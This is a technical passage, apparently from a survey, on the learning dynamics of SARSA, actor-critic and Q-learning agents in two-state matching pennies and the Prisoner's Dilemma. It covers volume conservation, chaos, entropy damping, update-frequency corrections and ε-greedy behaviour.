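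SARSA and actor-critic learners use the same value for the next state, so they differ only in the forgetting term. This term has the factor $1/\beta$ and disappears as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The actor-critic TD error doesn't contain $\beta$, so actor-critic play depends only on the product $\alpha\beta$.

Barfuss and colleagues checked both statements at $\gamma = 0.9$ by raising $\beta$ and lowering $\alpha$ while keeping $\alpha\beta$ fixed. The actor-critic path didn't change, and the SARSA path moved closer to it as $\beta$ grew. Q-learning does not approach the same limit, because it values the next state by the agent's best action there, not by what the agent does on average.

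With $\alpha\beta$ held constant, each SARSA update still multiplies the log-ratios by $1-\alpha$, so the agents forget more slowly as $\beta$ grows and $\alpha$ shrinks, but they do not stop forgetting. Over a fixed number of updates, SARSA thus comes arbitrarily close to actor-critic, but its long-run behaviour can be quite different. With $\alpha\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the values from the run with the low learning rate, the stability condition implies that the even mix is stable for SARSA up to a $\beta$ of about 99. At $\beta = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.002$, a SARSA pair follows the actor-critic path closely for the first few dozen updates, but a pair that starts near the even mix settles on it after several thousand updates. Above a $\beta$ of about 99, the even mix is unstable for SARSA too, and forgetting only keeps the log-ratios from growing without limit.

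## Actor-critic learners: conserved volume, chaos and the effect of entropy

The actor-critic learners of Barfuss and colleagues have no forgetting term, and in numerical runs they either stopped near a corner or wandered irregularly. Because they moved in finite steps, it is hard to tell how much of this behaviour comes from the learning rule and how much from overshooting. Geng and colleagues took the limit of zero step size, proved some constraints on the resulting flow's behaviour, and then added exploration through an entropy term.

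### A fast critic and a slow actor

After every round, the critic corrects its estimate for the action just taken by a fraction $\alpha_Q$ of the TD error. The actor then adjusts its probabilities in every state. It looks for probabilities that give a high average value and a high entropy, and that stay close to the current ones. Entropy, $-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$, is largest for an even mix and zero when one action is certain. Its weight $\eta$ determines how much value the actor gives up to keep its play mixed. With two actions, the log-ratio $z$ of heads to tails changes in each round by

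$$\alpha_X\big[\tilde Q(\text{heads}) - \tilde Q(\text{tails}) - \eta z\big]$$

where $\tilde Q$ stands for the critic's estimates and $\alpha_X$ is the actor's learning rate.

The analysis assumes that $\alpha_X$ is much smaller than $\alpha_Q$, and $\alpha_Q$ much smaller than 1. The simulations used $\alpha_Q = 0.01$ and $\alpha_X = 10^{-7}$. Near the even mix in the two-state game, an agent updates each of its four estimates about once in four rounds, so an old error fades over some 400 rounds, or several thousand if $\gamma$ is close to 1. A log-ratio needs ten million rounds to change by 1 when the gap between the action values is 1. The critic therefore always has nearly correct values for the current strategies, and true values can replace the estimates. With time measured in units of $1/\alpha_X$ rounds, learning follows

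$$\dot z = D(z) - \eta z$$

Here $z$ lists the log-ratios of all agents in all states, and $D(z)$ lists the gaps between the true action values.

In their version of two-state matching pennies, agent 1 is the matcher in state A, and the state switches whenever it plays heads. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be agent 1's probabilities of heads in the two states, with log-ratios $u_A$ and $u_B$, and let $y_A, y_B$ and $v_A, v_B$ be the same for agent 2. The equations are then

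$$\dot u_A = (2y_A-1) + \gamma\Delta - \eta u_A, \qquad \dot u_B = (1-2y_B) - \gamma\Delta - \eta u_B$$

$$\dot v_A = (1-2x_A) - \eta v_A, \qquad \dot v_B = (2x_B-1) - \eta v_B$$

The two states affect each other only through $\Delta$, the amount by which state B is worth more to agent 1 than state A:

$$\Delta = \frac{R_B - R_A}{m}, \qquad m = 1-\gamma+\gamma(x_A+x_B)$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are agent 1's average rewards in the two states.

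### The volume that learning conserves

Set $\eta = 0$ and follow a small patch of starting points in the four-dimensional space of log-ratios. Its volume grows at a relative rate equal to the sum of four derivatives, each measuring how the speed of one log-ratio depends on that log-ratio itself. Agent 2's two derivatives are zero, because the speeds of its log-ratios depend only on agent 1's play. Agent 1's speeds depend on its own play through $\Delta$. Writing $D_A$ and $D_B$ for agent 1's two gaps, differentiation gives

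$$\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial x_A} = -\frac{D_A}{m}, \qquad \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial x_B} = \frac{D_B}{m}$$

A probability $x$ changes at $x(1-x)$ times the speed of its log-ratio, so the volume of the patch grows at the relative rate

$$-\frac{\gamma}{m}\big[x_A(1-x_A)D_A + x_B(1-x_B)D_B\big] = -\frac{\gamma}{m}\,(\dot x_A + \dot x_B) = -\frac{d}{dt}\ln m$$

Whenever $m$ falls by some factor, the volume rises by the same factor, and the product of the two stays constant.

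Geng and colleagues proved this for every game with finitely many agents, states and actions, whether or not it is zero-sum. The weight is the determinant $w = \det(I - \gamma T)$, where $T$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the current strategies and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the two-state game $w = (1-\gamma)m$. Their proof works the same way. An agent's gap in a state depends on its own log-ratio there only through the values of later states. Differentiating the determinant gives the same terms with the opposite sign, and everything cancels in the sum over actions, states and agents. At $\gamma = 0$ the weight is 1, and the theorem reduces to conservation of area in the one-state game.

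The weight lies between $(1-\gamma)^K$ and $(1+\gamma)^K$ in a game with $K$ states. In the two-state game $m$ lies between $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, so the volume of a patch can change by a factor of at most $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 39 at $\gamma = 0.95$, however long the agents learn. An equilibrium that attracted its surroundings would shrink the volume of a patch of nearby starting points towards zero. The theorem therefore rules out an attracting equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability. The same argument excludes attracting limit cycles and strange attractors (bounded chaotic sets that draw in nearby trajectories) away from the edges of the strategy space.

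The flow can still be chaotic, because a patch can keep its volume while it stretches in one direction and shrinks in another. A trajectory in four dimensions has four Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction. Without exploration they add up to zero, so a positive exponent must come with a negative one. Cheung and Piliouras inferred chaos under multiplicative weights from growing volume. Volume does not keep growing under the actor-critic flow, so evidence of chaos has to come from measured exponents.

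The theorem also doesn't keep learners away from the corners, which are infinitely far away in log-ratios. Geng and colleagues found that learners without exploration can settle on permanent defection in a two-state prisoner's dilemma, but two-state matching pennies has no such resting point.

### Farsighted agents and chaos

Geng and colleagues ran the two-state game without exploration from a single starting point. Agent 1 initially plays heads with probability 0.62 in state A and 0.92 in state B, and agent 2 does so with probabilities 0.23 and 0.87.

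At $\gamma = 0$ each state is a separate game of matching pennies, and the learners trace a closed loop in each. The conserved quantity $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ determines the size of each loop. From this starting point, probabilities swing between 0.21 and 0.79 in state A and between 0.03 and 0.97 in state B. The period is about 14 time units in state A and 20 in state B, or roughly 140 and 200 million rounds at the learning rate of the simulations. The four probabilities together therefore generally move quasi-periodically.

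With $\gamma > 0$, learning can move a pair from one loop to another. The sum $L$ of $\ln[p(1-p)]$ over the four probabilities, which is constant at $\gamma = 0$, now changes at the rate $2\gamma\Delta(x_B - x_A)$. This effect is strongest when agent 1 rarely plays heads, because each state then lasts longer and being in the right one matters more. Suppose agent 1 plays heads 5 per cent of the time in both states and agent 2 plays heads 90 per cent of the time in both. Agent 1 wins 14 per cent of rounds in state A and 86 per cent in state B, and each state lasts about twenty rounds. In state A, heads has an immediate advantage of 0.8 for agent 1. The prospect of reaching state B adds 0.65 to this at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 4.7 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

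At $\gamma = 0.5$ the simulated paths were more intricate than closed loops but stayed close to the equations' solutions. At $\gamma = 0.95$ simulation and theory agreed at first and then separated. To find out why, the researchers solved the equations again with all four starting probabilities raised by 0.001, and again with all four lowered by 0.001. These two solutions and the original diverged from one another. Small errors from sampling or a slightly lagging critic would have the same effect. The largest Lyapunov exponent was close to zero for much of the range of $\gamma$ and became positive at high values.

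These exponents come from one starting point. Regular and chaotic motion often coexist in flows that conserve volume, as Sato and colleagues found in rock-paper-scissors, so the discount factor at which chaos appears may depend on the starting point.

### Entropy as damping

The term $-\eta z$ pulls every log-ratio towards zero at a speed proportional to its size. Solving the equation gives

$$z(t) = e^{-\eta t}z(0) + \int_0^t e^{-\eta(t-s)}\,D(z(s))\,ds$$

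so a log-ratio is a sum of past advantages in which older ones count for less. The memory lasts about $1/\eta$ time units, or ten at $\eta = 0.1$, which is less than one turn around the even mix. An agent can only keep a strong preference if the advantage behind it persists. At $\eta = 0.1$, playing heads 99 per cent of the time requires a steady gap of 0.46 in its favour.

Each of the four log-ratios also lowers the growth rate of volume by $\eta$, so the four Lyapunov exponents sum to $-4\eta$. The damping keeps the learners away from the edges as well. Geng and colleagues showed that every log-ratio eventually stays within a fixed bound, proportional to $1/\eta$ and to the largest possible gap in values. In the two-state game that gap is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so log-ratios could still reach 200 at $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The bound rules out little beyond an endless drift to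 a corner.

They also showed that an equilibrium is exponentially stable if and only if $\eta$ exceeds the real part of every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of $D$ at that equilibrium.

Near the even mix, the link between the states is negligible, so the dynamics in state A reduce to $\dot u_A \approx v_A/2$ and $\dot v_A \approx -u_A/2$. State B has the same equations with the signs reversed. The eigenvalues are $\pm i/2$ in each state and become $-\eta \pm i/2$ with exploration, so any positive $\eta$ makes the even mix locally stable, whatever the discount factor. One turn takes $4\pi$ time units and multiplies the distance from the even mix by $e^{-4\pi\eta}$, which is 0.28 at $\eta = 0.1$.

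This condition applies only close to the equilibrium, and the chaos at high $\gamma$ occurs further out. However, when $\eta > 0$ there is no other equilibrium where the learners could settle. At any equilibrium, agent 1's log-ratios determine agent 2's, and substituting these into agent 1's equations gives $h(u_A) = \gamma\Delta$ and $h(u_B) = -\gamma\Delta$, where $h$ is an increasing odd function. Hence $u_B = -u_A$. Agent 1 then earns the same average reward in both states, so $\Delta$ and all the log-ratios are zero.

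With enough entropy, convergence from every start follows from the sum $L$. With exploration it changes at the rate

$$\dot L = 2\gamma\Delta(x_B-x_A) + \eta\sum (2p-1)\,z$$

where the sum runs over the four probabilities $p$ and their log-ratios $z$. Let $S$ be the sum of the four values of $(2p-1)^2$. A log-ratio is always at least twice as large as its bias $2p-1$, so the exploration term is at least $2\eta S$. The other term is at most $\gamma S/2$ in size, because $|R_B - R_A| \le S/4$ and $|x_B - x_A| \le m$. If $\eta > \gamma/4$, then $L$ rises everywhere except at the even mix, where it has its maximum, and every pair that starts with some chance of each action converges there.

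At $\gamma = 0.95$ this argument requires $\eta$ above 0.24, and at $\eta = 0.1$ it covers discount factors only up to 0.4. In experiments at $\eta = 0.1$, the largest exponent was negative at every discount factor, including those above 0.4. At $\gamma = 0.95$, play from ten randomly chosen starting points always converged to the even mix through shrinking oscillations. Ten trajectories can't rule out a small region where play never settles, and with much less entropy at least one of the four exponents could still be positive. It remains uncertain how little entropy is enough at a high discount factor.

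### SARSA as an actor-critic learner with entropy

In the batch limit of Barfuss and colleagues, the SARSA learner's TD error contains the forgetting term $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln X_{sa}$, and the paper scales rewards by $1-\gamma$. At each update, a log-ratio therefore changes by

$$\alpha\beta\Big[(1-\gamma)D(z) - \frac{z}{\beta}\Big] = h\big[D(z) - \eta z\big], \qquad h = \alpha\beta(1-\gamma), \quad \eta = \frac{1}{\beta(1-\gamma)}$$

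The bracket on the right is the vector field of Geng and colleagues. SARSA in the batch limit follows that field in steps of size $h$. If both papers scaled rewards the same way, the weight on entropy would be the temperature, $1/\beta$. The actor-critic learner of Barfuss and colleagues takes steps of the same size with $\eta = 0$. Q-learning has the same damping as SARSA but a different $D$.

The step $h$ and the weight $\eta$ take the following values in the four 2019 runs, all with $\beta = 5$.

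| $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ | Step $h$ | SARSA's $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

SARSA ended in a cycle only in the second run, which has by far the largest step. The global condition $\eta > \gamma/4$ becomes $\beta\gamma(1-\gamma) < 4$, which holds at every discount factor if $\beta$ is below 16. So at $\beta = 5$ the flow always converges, and SARSA's cycles come entirely from the step size.

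The 2026 experiments used little exploration. By the same conversion, $\eta = 0.1$ at $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to $\beta = 200$ in the units of the 2019 paper, which gives one fortieth as much exploration as $\beta = 5$.

### Why the two studies disagree about chaos

Barfuss and colleagues found a positive largest Lyapunov exponent for actor-critic learners at every discount factor $\gamma$, and the exponent tended to fall as $\gamma$ rose. Geng and colleagues found a positive exponent only at high $\gamma$. Both studies use the same game apart from its labels, and their vector fields are the same without exploration. They differ in reward scaling, step size and starting point.

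Reward scaling cannot explain the difference in sign. In the flow without entropy, multiplying every gap by $1-\gamma$ only slows the motion, which multiplies the exponent by the same factor, so an exponent of zero stays zero.

Finite steps can make an exponent positive. Near the even mix, a step of size $h$ multiplies four-dimensional volume by $(1+h^2/4)^2$, whereas the flow keeps it almost constant. In the 2019 runs at $\alpha = 0.8$, this factor is 18 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 1.08 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Overshooting drives the pair outwards until it stops near a corner, where, as calculated earlier, the exponent is at least the step size $h = \alpha\beta(1-\gamma)$. At $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 5$ this equals $4(1-\gamma)$, which falls as $\gamma$ rises. Large steps therefore probably made the 2019 exponents positive, and reward scaling probably made them fall with $\gamma$ by shrinking the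 steps.

The runs at $\alpha = 0.02$ have much smaller steps and need a separate explanation. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the step was only 0.01, which is close to the flow, and the irregular motion is consistent with the chaos that Geng and colleagues found at high discount factors. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the states hardly affect each other, because the link between them adds at most 0.11 to any gap. If we ignore that link, the 2019 starting point puts the pair on loops with periods of about 410 updates in state 1 and about 150 in state 2. An agent's average reward depends on both loops, so it would look irregular on a plot even if the motion were quasi-periodic. Overshooting also widens the loops and lengthens their periods as the run goes on.

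The starting point may still matter, because the 2019 runs began much closer to the edge in state 1. One could check this by computing exponents from the 2019 start with smaller and smaller learning rates.

### Entropy in larger zero-sum games

In a 2026 algorithm called KLENT, the actor also maximises value plus entropy, with a penalty for moving away from its current strategy. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, studied it both in matching pennies and in board games. With $\eta$ for the weight on entropy and $\kappa$ for the weight on the penalty, each update is a step of size $1/(\eta+\kappa)$ along the same vector field. For zero-sum games with one state they proved that learning converges near the equilibrium if

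$$\eta(\eta+2\kappa) > \tfrac14\|R\|^2$$

where $\|R\|$ is the spectral norm of the payoff matrix, a measure of its size. For matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and $-1$ the right-hand side is 1. With payoffs of 1 and 0 it is 1/4, and the condition is then the same as the one-state threshold $\alpha < 8/(4+b^2)$.

Their experiments on matching pennies agreed with the predicted boundary. At $\kappa = 1$, the learners converged with $\eta = 0.5$, where the left-hand side is 1.25, and oscillated with $\eta = 0.3$, where it is 0.69. Near the even mix, each update multiplies the distance from it by 0.94 when $\eta = 0.5$ and by 1.09 when $\eta = 0.3$.

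Ota and colleagues then trained neural networks by self-play on Animal Shogi (a small form of Japanese chess), Gardner Chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. Performance fell in all five games when they removed the entropy term. In Animal Shogi the win rate against a fixed opponent rose to 75 per cent and then declined, while the entropy of the agent's play dropped almost to zero. These results give the damping argument limited support, because players in these games take turns and see the whole board, so good play does not require randomising. The decline may also have other causes, such as too little variety in the training games.

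Games with hidden information are a closer test because players often have to randomise, as in matching pennies. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) trained agents with seven algorithms on five such games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish. They measured exploitability, the average result a perfect opponent would achieve against the trained agent if each played each side half the time. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

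Across 7,000 training runs, three general-purpose actor-critic methods with an entropy bonus did best, and none of the algorithms designed specifically for such games outperformed them. Average exploitability was lowest when the entropy coefficient was between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven widely used software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons may have undervalued these methods because they used too little entropy. The sweep started at about 0.006, so it did not include runs with no entropy bonus, and the other settings varied at the same time. The coefficients are not directly comparable with $\eta = 0.1$ in the two-state game, because the training code rescales the estimated advantages.

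In most of these games, a constant weight on entropy keeps exploitability above zero, because it leads at best to a quantal response equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes this of magnetic mirror descent, one of the three methods that did best. Regularised Nash dynamics avoids the problem by penalising distance from a reference strategy and periodically resetting the reference to the current strategy. It provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, but in the runs of Rudolph and colleagues its deep-learning version usually ended up more exploitable than the methods with a plain entropy bonus.

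## Sampled Q-learning compared with its equations

The replicator equation with exploration and the batch limit both describe learners that update all their estimates at every step, whereas an ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate of the action it played. A small learning rate averages out the randomness in the rewards but does not remove this mismatch. A learner that plays heads nine times out of ten updates its estimate for heads nine times as often as its estimate for tails, however small $\alpha$ is.

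### What one update per round changes

Take the matcher from the five rounds played by hand, with $\beta = 5$, $\gamma = 0$ and an estimate for tails 0.2 above the one for heads. It shows heads with probability $p = 0.27$ and faces a mismatcher with $q = 0.73$. According to the standard equation, the matcher's log-ratio rises by $\alpha\beta \times 0.66$ per round. If the matcher updates only the action it has just played, the average change is

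$$\alpha\beta\big[\,p\,(q - Q_{\text{heads}}) - (1-p)\,(1-q-Q_{\text{tails}})\,\big]$$

which depends on the estimates themselves and not only on the gap between them.

| Estimates, heads / tails | Change if both actions update | Change if only the played action updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

(Changes are in units of $\alpha\beta$.) The three matchers play identically at the start, but the one with high estimates shifts towards heads more than three times as fast as the one with low estimates. With high estimates, every loss on tails produces a large negative prediction error, and the matcher plays tails most of the time. With low estimates, the one for tails is already close to its true value of 0.27, so nearly all the learning comes from the rare rounds in which the matcher plays heads. How the pair's play changes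 next therefore depends on all four estimates, not only on the two probabilities.

### Changing the algorithm to fit the equations

David Goll, Jobst Heitzig and Wolfram Barfuss recount the history in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*. The 2003 derivation by Tuyls and colleagues made the assumption without stating it, and in 2010 Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls traced the gap between simulations and theory to the update frequencies. They kept the equations and altered the learner, because the idealised dynamics were more stable. In their frequency-adjusted Q-learning, the step for an action that has probability $x_a$ is

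$$\alpha \min\!\Big(\frac{c}{x_a},\,1\Big)$$

where $c$ is a constant below 1. In essence this is the division by probability described earlier, and it gives every action the same average step per round, $\alpha c$. In the example above, all three matchers would then shift at the same speed.

The minimum keeps any step from exceeding $\alpha$, but it also limits the correction. With $c = 0.1$, the value of an action with probability 0.01 changes at an average rate of $0.01\alpha$ instead of $0.1\alpha$, ten times too slowly. In matching pennies with $\beta = 5$ and $\gamma = 0$, probabilities can fall to 0.0067, so the algorithm fully matches the equations only if $c$ is at most 0.0067. Learning then takes about 150 times as many rounds as the equations predict for the same $\alpha$.

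Frequency adjustment restores the match between sampled Q-learning and its equations. Kaisers's thesis, *Learning against Learning*, uses this match to prove that frequency-adjusted learners converge in games with two players and two actions each. How far from the Nash equilibria they end up depends on how much they explore.

### Changing the batch size

Batches deal with the same problem by another route, as long as they are large enough. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, give a formula that covers everything between one round and infinitely many. In a game with one state, a batch of $B$ rounds contains an action of probability $x$ at least once with probability

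$$1 - (1-x)^B$$

and the action's estimate moves at $\alpha$ times this rate per batch. At $B = 1$ the factor is $x$, as for an ordinary learner. As $B$ grows it approaches 1 for every action, which gives the batch equations. For $x = 0.05$ it is already 0.96 at $B = 64$. For an action with probability 0.0067 it is only 0.35 at that size, and it takes about 700 rounds per batch to bring it above 0.99.

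An action also has to occur often enough for its average reward to be accurate. The random part of each update shrinks like $1/\sqrt{B}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. In a batch of 1,000, an action with probability 0.01 occurs about ten times, and the average of ten wins and losses can be far from the true value.

These two requirements are consistent with the batch sizes that work in practice. According to Goll and colleagues, simulations in Barfuss (2021), *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, agreed well with the batch equations for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for smaller ones. At those batch sizes, the Q-learners that needed about 600 updates to reach the even mix at $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ would need between 600,000 and 6 million rounds. The actor-critic simulations of Geng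 and colleagues achieve this agreement without batches, because their critic learns much faster than their actor.

### Changing the equations to fit the algorithm

Goll and colleagues left the algorithm alone and put the update frequencies into the equations. They replaced each sampled update by its average, given the current estimates:

$$Q_a' = Q_a + \alpha\,x_a\Big[r_a + \gamma \max_b Q_b - Q_a\Big]$$

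Here $r_a$ is the average reward of action $a$ against the opponent's current strategy, and $x_a$ is the learner's own softmax probability of playing it. These equations differ from the older ones only in the factor $x_a$. The reward is not multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The model has four variables, two estimates for each player, and its fixed point still gives the quantal response equilibrium.

The test game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, not matching pennies. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defection always gives a higher payoff, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a temperature of 1, the older equations predict that both players settle within a few hundred rounds on cooperating with probability 0.227, whatever the discount factor.

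Sampled Q-learners matched the equations only in some settings. At $\gamma = 0$ they ended up around the predicted point, though by different routes. At $\gamma = 0.8$, with initial estimates near zero, Goll and colleagues show two individual runs that took a different course.

In the first run, the players started with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48. Within a few hundred rounds, one was defecting almost always while the other cooperated about a quarter of the time. This lasted for about 70,000 rounds, after which both players' probabilities began to oscillate and never stopped. In the second run, the players started at 0.9 and 0.7 and moved to almost complete cooperation. They stayed there for about two million rounds, shifted to the same unequal behavior as in the first run, and then began the same oscillation.

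After a million rounds of the second run, the two selfish learners appeared to have learned to cooperate. Goll and colleagues call such phases metastable because the estimates are still drifting even though play looks settled. Their equations reproduce the phases and their approximate length.

The phases are long because softmax rarely selects an action with a low estimate, so that estimate is rarely updated. In the lopsided phase, the defector's estimate for defection is close to its target of 10.4, while the target for cooperation is 9.1. If both estimates were correct, this player would cooperate more than a fifth of the time. But if its estimate for cooperation is stuck at 2, the gap is 8.4 and the probability of cooperation is about $e^{-8.4}$, or one round in 4,400. Each of those rounds closes only one per cent of the distance to the target. Cooperation becomes more frequent as the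 gap narrows, and the waits add up to roughly 75,000 rounds. In the cooperative phase, the estimates for cooperation approach $3/(1-0.8) = 15$, so a player with an estimate of 2 for defection would defect once in about 440,000 rounds.

High starting estimates prevent this. When Goll and colleagues started all estimates around 25, the most that any play could be worth at $\gamma = 0.8$, the neglected action kept its attractive estimate until the player had tried it often, and the oscillations appeared without a metastable phase.

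### Where the threshold in the discount factor comes from

The game's fixed point becomes unstable when the discount factor rises above about 0.75. Every pair of learners that does not start with identical play then approaches a stable limit cycle. Goll and colleagues found this threshold by calculating eigenvalues numerically, but it can also be derived by hand.

Suppose player 2 cooperates slightly more than at the fixed point, by $\delta$, and player 1 less by the same amount. Player 1's average reward rises by $4\delta$ for defection and by $3\delta$ for cooperation. Let $g$ and $n$ be the resulting changes in its estimates for defection and cooperation. At the fixed point it defects in 77.3 per cent of rounds, so with time in units of $1/\alpha$ rounds

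$$\dot g = 0.773\,\big[4\delta - (1-\gamma)\,g\big], \qquad \dot n = 0.227\,\big[3\delta + \gamma g - n\big]$$

The softmax rule lowers player 1's probability of cooperation by $0.175\,(g-n)$. As long as the players deviate in opposite directions, this is also $\delta$. Substituting it leaves two linear equations, whose solutions grow if the coefficient of $g$ in the first and that of $n$ in the second add up to more than zero. Their sum is

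$$0.196 - 0.773\,(1-\gamma)$$

and it is positive when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.75.

The growth comes from updating the two actions at unequal frequencies. When player 2 cooperates more, both of player 1's actions become more valuable. Player 1 updates defection more than three times as often as cooperation, so its estimate for defection rises first and it defects more than the rewards justify. This makes player 2 worse off whatever it does. Player 2's estimate for defection falls first, so it cooperates even more. Forgetting counteracts this, but old values of the defection estimate decay at a rate proportional to $1-\gamma$, because the estimate is part of its own target. At a high discount factor, this decay is too slow to stop the growth.

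### The same model in matching pennies

At the even mix both players show heads and tails equally often. Goll and colleagues did not analyse this case, but the calculation is short. Each estimate gets an update in half of the rounds, and both targets contain the same term $\gamma \max_b Q_b$. Heads and tails absorb any change in that term at the same speed, so it cancels from the difference between them. Close to the even mix, the log-ratios follow

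$$u' = \Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)u + \frac{\alpha\beta}{4}\,v, \qquad v' = \Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)v - \frac{\alpha\beta}{4}\,u$$

with eigenvalues $1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}\big(1 \pm \frac{i\beta}{2}\big)$. The discount factor does not appear. The remaining direction, in which a player's two estimates rise or fall together, is stable as well, because the common level returns to its resting value at a rate proportional to $1-\gamma$. The even mix is therefore locally stable at every discount factor if

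$$\alpha < \frac{16}{4+\beta^2}$$

This is the batch map's condition with $\alpha/2$ in place of $\alpha$, as expected when each estimate gets half as many updates. The bound is 0.55 at $\beta = 5$ and 0.0064 at $\beta = 50$. If the rule multiplies rewards by $1-\gamma$, $\beta(1-\gamma)$ again replaces $\beta$.

The mechanism that makes Q-learners oscillate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is absent near the even mix of matching pennies. A sampled pair of learners still keeps fluctuating there, even though the averaged equations are stable. At the even mix, every reward is one half above or below its expected value, so each round moves each log-ratio up or down by $\alpha\beta/2$. Exploration pulls the log-ratios back toward zero at the rate $\alpha/2$. The two effects balance when each log-ratio has a standard deviation of about $\beta\sqrt{\alpha}/2$.

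At $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ this is 0.25, and a player's probability of heads typically strays about 0.06 from one half. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it mostly ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The two players' probabilities still tend to circle the even mix, about once every 500 rounds at $\alpha = 0.01$ and once every 50 at $\alpha = 0.1$. On a plot this can look like a ragged limit cycle, although the equations converge.

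The calculation is local, so it reveals little about pairs that start far from the even mix, where the frequencies differ, the level of the estimates matters and the discount factor no longer cancels. Freezes of millions of rounds still seem unlikely, because one player loses in every outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can keep earning 1 or 3 from the same action forever. In matching pennies, the estimate of an action that keeps losing shrinks by a fraction $\alpha(1-\gamma)$ each time the player uses it. At $\alpha = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\beta = 5$, it falls from its highest possible value, 5, to 0.2 in about 1,600 rounds, and by then the player is again reasonably likely to choose the neglected action. This does not settle whether a large cycle could persist alongside the stable even mix at a high discount factor, which could be tested by iterating the four-variable map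 from many starting points.

The cancellation also fails when the stakes are unequal. In the earlier game, where player 1 wins 2 on heads–heads and 1 on tails–tails, the players choose heads with probabilities 0.39 and 0.30 at the rest point for $\beta = 5$. Linearising the model at this point shows that the distance from it shrinks roughly like $e^{-0.5\alpha t}$ over $t$ rounds at $\gamma = 0$, and like $e^{-0.35\alpha t}$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A high discount factor therefore slows convergence in this game but does not prevent it when $\alpha$ is small. Other stakes need their own calculation. The Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that the risk is greatest when one move by the opponent raises or lowers the payoffs of both of a player's actions.

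### Greedy choice with occasional random moves

Many Q-learners use the ε-greedy rule instead of softmax. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks at random. With two actions, it therefore takes the one with the higher estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon/2$, however large the gap between the estimates. When the estimates cross, the probability of heads jumps, for example from 0.95 to 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

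Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009), in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ǫ-greedy Exploration*, weighted each estimate's rate of change by the probability of its action, sixteen years before Goll and colleagues did the same for softmax. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, turned this into a continuous-time system for all two-player, two-action games. Each of the four combinations of greedy actions has its own set of linear differential equations, and the system switches sets whenever a player's estimates cross.

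When both players favour heads in matching pennies with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the mismatcher earns 0.05 on average from heads and 0.95 from tails. Its estimate for heads falls towards 0.05 at a relative speed of 0.95, while its estimate for tails rises towards 0.95 at a relative speed of only 0.05. If the estimates start at 0.80 and 0.40, they meet at 0.42 after about $0.75/\alpha$ rounds. The mismatcher then favours tails, the matcher starts to lose, and the favoured actions cycle round the payoff table as in the five rounds played by hand.

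During the losing spell, exploration raises the neglected estimate from 0.40 to 0.42. In the winning spell that follows, the newly neglected estimate falls slightly. But while a neglected estimate is below one half, it rises faster in a losing spell than it falls in a winning one, so the estimates approach one half over many loops. Wunder and colleagues base their convergence theorem for matching pennies on this contraction, which they sketch but do not fully prove. How much each loop shrinks depends on $\varepsilon$, because the neglected action gets only a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the updates.

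Convergence has a weaker meaning here than under softmax. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an ε-greedy player shows heads with probability 0.95 or 0.05, never one half. It can only mix evenly over time, by switching its preferred action often so that each is preferred half the time. Wunder and colleagues therefore define convergence by the mix of actions over a short period. In a simulation of matching pennies with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, run for 100 time units (a million rounds), this mix approached the Nash equilibrium.

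Sometimes a player's estimates tie and stay tied for a while, which Wunder and colleagues call a sliding update. This happens when each estimate falls whenever it is the higher one. The player then alternates rapidly, choosing the action whose estimate falls more slowly more often. If the estimates fall at speeds of 0.1 and 0.3, the player chooses the first action three quarters of the time, which keeps them falling together. The share depends on these speeds, not on which action is better, so sliding can hold play far from any equilibrium. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* gives an example in a donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs the player $c$ and gives the other player $b$. Two identical learners with optimistic starting estimates end up with tied estimates, and cooperate more often than they defect, if $\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{c/b}$. With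 $b = 2$ and $c = 1$ the threshold is about 0.29, and the tied state disappears above it.

### The Spoiled Child

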